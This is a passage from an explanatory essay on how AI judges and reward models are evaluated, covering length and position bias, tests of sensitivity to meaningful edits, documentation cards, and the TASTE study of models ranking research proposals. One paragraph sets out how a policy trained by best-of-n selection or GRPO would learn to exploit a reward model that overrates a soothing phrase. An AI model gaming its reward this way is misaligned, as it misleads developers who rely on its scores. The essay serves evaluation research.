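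Agreement can also come from features that have little to do with quality. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, trained simple programs to predict benchmark labels from surface features alone, such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedging words. Given both answers in a pair, the programs matched the label 62 percent of the time on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67 percent on MT-Bench. Guessing would match it 50 percent of the time on all three.

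It is hard to keep answer length from helping a judge score well. RewardBench tried to stop judges from benefiting by favoring longer answers, but according to Chen and colleagues, it created the opposite problem, and a judge that always picks the shorter answer is now right on about 60 percent of pairs. RM-Bench handles style better. It presents each answer in three styles and compares every combination, and the reward models scored only 55 percent.

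The best judges get more than 90 percent of the RewardBench pairs right, so surface features can't explain most of what they do, but these features could still explain a difference of a few points between two judges. The MT-Bench result is harder to interpret because its labels are people's votes. People may have preferred answers because they were longer or better formatted, or better answers may tend to look different, and Chen and colleagues can't tell which.

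Norman and colleagues found that the 21 judges barely favored longer answers on MT-Bench. For each judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was at most about 0.01. This is surprising, because the judges agreed with most of the human votes, and surface features predict those votes fairly well. Perhaps formatting matters more than length. The researchers caution that they used only one prompt for comparing answers.

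Even when the labels are good, a judge's agreement with them doesn't show why it made its choices. The judge that picked the better advertisement because of its emojis was still scored as correct.

### Why accuracy may not predict the result of training

A held-out test measures how often a reward model makes mistakes, but training depends more on whether the policy can find those mistakes. Suppose a reward model ranks all ordinary answers correctly but gives its highest score to any answer that contains a certain soothing phrase. If one answer in a hundred contains the phrase, only about 2 percent of random pairs include it, so the model's accuracy is at least 98 percent.

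Suppose a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one contains the phrase is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent, and whenever that happens, an answer with the phrase scores highest. In GRPO training with eight answers per prompt, about 8 percent of groups would contain the phrase at first. Training would reinforce the phrase each time it appeared, so later groups would contain it more often. The result on the held-out pairs would stay the same, because those pairs came from other writers.

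Another reward model might be right on only 90 percent of pairs but make all its mistakes when comparing answers of nearly equal quality. It would score lower on the benchmark but do much less damage in training.

The most direct way to compare reward models is to train a policy with each one and see which policy is best, but this is too expensive to do routinely. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for a cheaper substitute by calculating 12 measures of reward model quality in 12 domains, using human preferences and questions with checkable answers. They then ran full training with different reward models and had people on a public platform compare the resulting policies, to see which measures best predicted people's preferences. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, was the first explicitly linked to people's preferences among policies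 after training.

That link makes the benchmark more useful to a developer than accuracy on an arbitrary set of pairs. It doesn't establish whether the resulting policy is good, because the final standard is still what people on the platform preferred. A developer should also check the trained policy against criteria not used in its reward, since the medical policies gave less appropriate answers even as their rubric scores rose.

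### When a verdict should change

Consistency is easier to measure than validity, but a consistent judge isn't necessarily a valid one. Norman and colleagues had 16 of their judges evaluate the same pairs three to five times. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, with a reliability of 0.992 out of a possible 1, but it also had the worst position bias. The researchers showed it every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have favored each position half the time. Qwen favored one position about 69 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder version of the same problem.

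High consistency is unsurprising here because the researchers used a setting that makes a model choose its most probable word every time. It also does not rule out bias, since a judge that favors the first answer will do so again when the test is repeated.

Switching the order of the answers is a better test. The switch changed 9 percent of the median judge's verdicts on MT-Bench and 17 percent on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure rose from 13 to 38 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Judges with built-in reasoning had it turned off, so these results may understate what the newer models can do.

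All these tests check for changes in the verdict that shouldn't happen, so a judge that gave every answer 7 out of 10 would pass them. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested whether judges change their verdict when they should.

The judges were tested on short scientific claims and had to detect when a claim went further than the evidence supports. Some edits to the claims widened their scope, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins". Others made a claim stronger without widening its scope, for example by deleting "may" or adding "substantially and consistently". A third kind changed only the formatting, word order or level of formality, which shouldn't affect the verdict.

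Three people, rather than an AI model, decided which edits mattered. They read all 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence was the edited one, and said whether the second claimed more than the evidence allowed. Of the 288 edits meant to matter, 246 passed this check, compared with only 96 of the 190 meant to be harmless. None of the edits that lengthened a sentence by padding or elaborating passed, because the readers couldn't agree that they were harmless.

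Seven judges then graded the sentences. For each judge, the researchers chose a cutoff that turned its grades into verdicts and kept at least 90 percent of verdicts unchanged after harmless edits. At those cutoffs, the judges on average kept their verdict after 94.5 percent of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9 percent of the edits that mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, changing its verdict after 56 percent of the edits that mattered, while Llama 4 Scout did so after 9 percent.

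All seven judges detected edits that broadened a claim more often (38 percent on average) than edits that made it stronger (26 percent). They did worst on edits that removed a hedge, detecting 21 percent of them. In a medical answer, such an edit could turn "this may be a migraine" into "this is a migraine". Nobody has shown that judges would miss the change in medical answers, but developers of health chatbots should test whether they do.

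The study is limited because its judges were mostly small or inexpensive models and its construct was a single fault in short scientific claims. Some judges used so few different grades that a change could affect their assessment without changing the verdict. GLM-4.7-Flash had only two usable cutoffs. Because the padding edits were removed, the 94.5 percent figure also provides no evidence about length.

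The design is still the most useful part, because anyone can copy it. For the stroke question, a developer could pair the switch from "today" to "on Monday" with harmless edits, such as putting the same advice in bullet points. Chen and colleagues also show why the two rates shouldn't be averaged. A judge that never changes its verdict and one that changes it after every edit would both score 50 percent, though neither would be useful. Chen and colleagues instead report both rates and discount the second unless the first is high enough, which an evaluator would call a profile with a bar.

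### Protocols and documentation

Norman and colleagues propose a minimum set of checks before anyone uses an AI judge. They want developers to report agreement corrected for chance, show the judge each pair in both orders, and repeat the test at least three times. They also want developers to use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers. If a judge is very consistent, developers should confirm that its position bias is below 0.10.

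These checks are easy to run and would catch some bad judges. But the limit of 0.10 is loose, since it allows a judge to favor the first answer 59 percent of the time. None of the checks tests whether a judge notices the edits that matter, so a judge could pass them all and still miss most of those edits.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) adds two more things to examine. The first is whether the judges on a panel make independent mistakes. If they don't, the panel is little better than a single judge. The second is whether someone can audit the procedure, including how the software handles verdicts it can't parse. If it counts these as ties, for example, a model's score will depend partly on how well the judge formats its replies.

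The scheme in *LLJ Cards* comes closer to the range of the Program Evaluation Standards. It has 45 questions on five cards, which cover the context, the criteria, the trial stage, the final system and the evaluation of the judge. Some questions would be familiar to any evaluator, such as who the audience is and how the final score is computed. Others require users to consider whose values the criteria embed, what harm a mistaken result could do, and whether anyone should be evaluating the concept at all.

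Evaluating a judge includes asking how the developer decided to stop adjusting it. A developer who tries forty prompts and reports the agreement rate of the best one will probably overstate how often the judge agrees with labels in general, since some prompts will have done well by luck. An evaluation team makes much the same mistake when it keeps changing the weights on its criteria until the answer looks right. Labels that the developer didn't use to choose the prompt would give a fairer figure.

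The cards also recommend a trial on a small sample that includes difficult cases, with tests for unacceptable behavior. People can often agree more easily on what a judge must never do than on what makes it good. For example, on the stroke question, the judge must never pass an answer that recommends waiting until Monday.

*LLJ Cards* borrows a principle from measurement theory, that validity depends on how and where a score is used rather than being fixed for the test. A judge that does well on summaries of book reviews may be unsafe for summaries that doctors rely on, yet researchers often assume that a judge validated in one study will work in another. Even in the same setting, an old validation may no longer apply, because the company behind a closed model may update it without notice.

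The paper proposes the cards but does not test whether filling them in helps people build better judges. A completed card records only what the developer believes. The accountability standards also call for an outside check, which requires access to the judge, or at least to its verdicts and the labels.

### Judging research proposals

Meta-evaluation is hardest where there is no answer key and even experts disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can choose between proposals for AI safety research. This matters to developers who want AI systems to do such research, because someone has to decide which projects are worth doing.

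Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, many of them in response to questions derived from real ones. Four experienced researchers independently scored each set of proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

Before the discussion, researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time. Among preferences held with strong confidence after the discussion, agreement was 68 percent. Part of this increase comes from dropping the less confident judgments. It can't come from researchers giving way to each other, because the study always compared them with people from a separate discussion. Some of the original disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal. These results modestly support Stake's view that a first impression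 improves under criticism, and they suggest that quick labels from annotators who never talk to each other contain avoidable mistakes.

Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers' scores would agree with the label 77 percent of the time on these pairs, assuming a different person scored each proposal. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent.

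The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both are strong at other tasks. With so few pairs, each figure could be off by about 10 points in either direction, so the results don't establish an order among the models, and even Fable 5 may be little better than chance.

Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, getting 69 percent right. This is one reason Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. If those pairs are among the 92, Fable 5 got only about four of the other 18 right. The researchers also found some evidence that models comparing two proposals for the same question give too much weight to how well each one answers it. Such a model has a criterion, but weights it far more heavily than the researchers do.

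The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because the researchers had discussed the proposals, while each model judged them on its own. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The labels also record which proposal researchers preferred, and nobody has carried out the projects to see which would have taught them more.

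A model may be able to design a good experiment and still judge poorly which project deserves the effort, so the result doesn't mean that AI models are poor at research in general. A developer should test a model's judgment of projects separately from its other research skills.

### Evaluators under the same test

Program evaluators don't often meet their own standards. Nunns and colleagues examined 30 New Zealand reports from 2010 to 2013, and only 13 based an evaluative conclusion on stated criteria or other points of comparison. In a Canadian study by Hurteau and colleagues, none of the 40 reports described how the evaluators had synthesized their information.

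On that last point only, an AI judge with a published rubric and formula is better documented than any of those 40 reports, because a reader can recompute its score. The formula may still be bad, as the medical training experiments showed for the weighted sum.

In a review cited by MacDonald, Jane Davidson found that the evaluators behind half a dozen reports had answered the evaluation questions with "free associations" to whatever data seemed relevant. William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Laura Leviton, who wrote a standard account of evaluation theory, thought that much of the time evaluators did something like the first three steps of the general logic, but that they did the fourth less often.

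These studies are small, and most of the reports are more than a decade old. The studies also cover only what evaluators wrote, which may leave out some of what they thought. An evaluator might have weighed the findings carefully but cut the explanation to keep the report short, or the client might not have wanted a verdict. But whatever the cause, readers can't check reasoning they can't see, which was the main argument for making the steps explicit.

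A norm can be sound even if few people follow it, but there seems to be no study showing that evaluators who state their criteria, standards and synthesis rule reach better conclusions than those who don't. MacDonald drew on more than 60 sources and found little empirical research on how evaluators reach overall conclusions. Much of the literature consists of evaluators theorizing from different philosophical positions.

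This weakens the theory's authority more on whether explicit steps lead to better verdicts than on whether they let other people find mistakes. Evaluators need an experiment to show that verdicts improve, and can't settle the question by citing how widely their textbooks agree. The benefit for finding mistakes hardly needs testing, since nobody can criticize a weight they can't see.

In a simple experiment, researchers could give several teams the same evidence about a program, with a few errors planted in it, and have half of the teams write down their criteria, standards and synthesis rule before reaching a verdict. They could then compare how often the teams within each half agreed with one another and how many of the errors each half caught.
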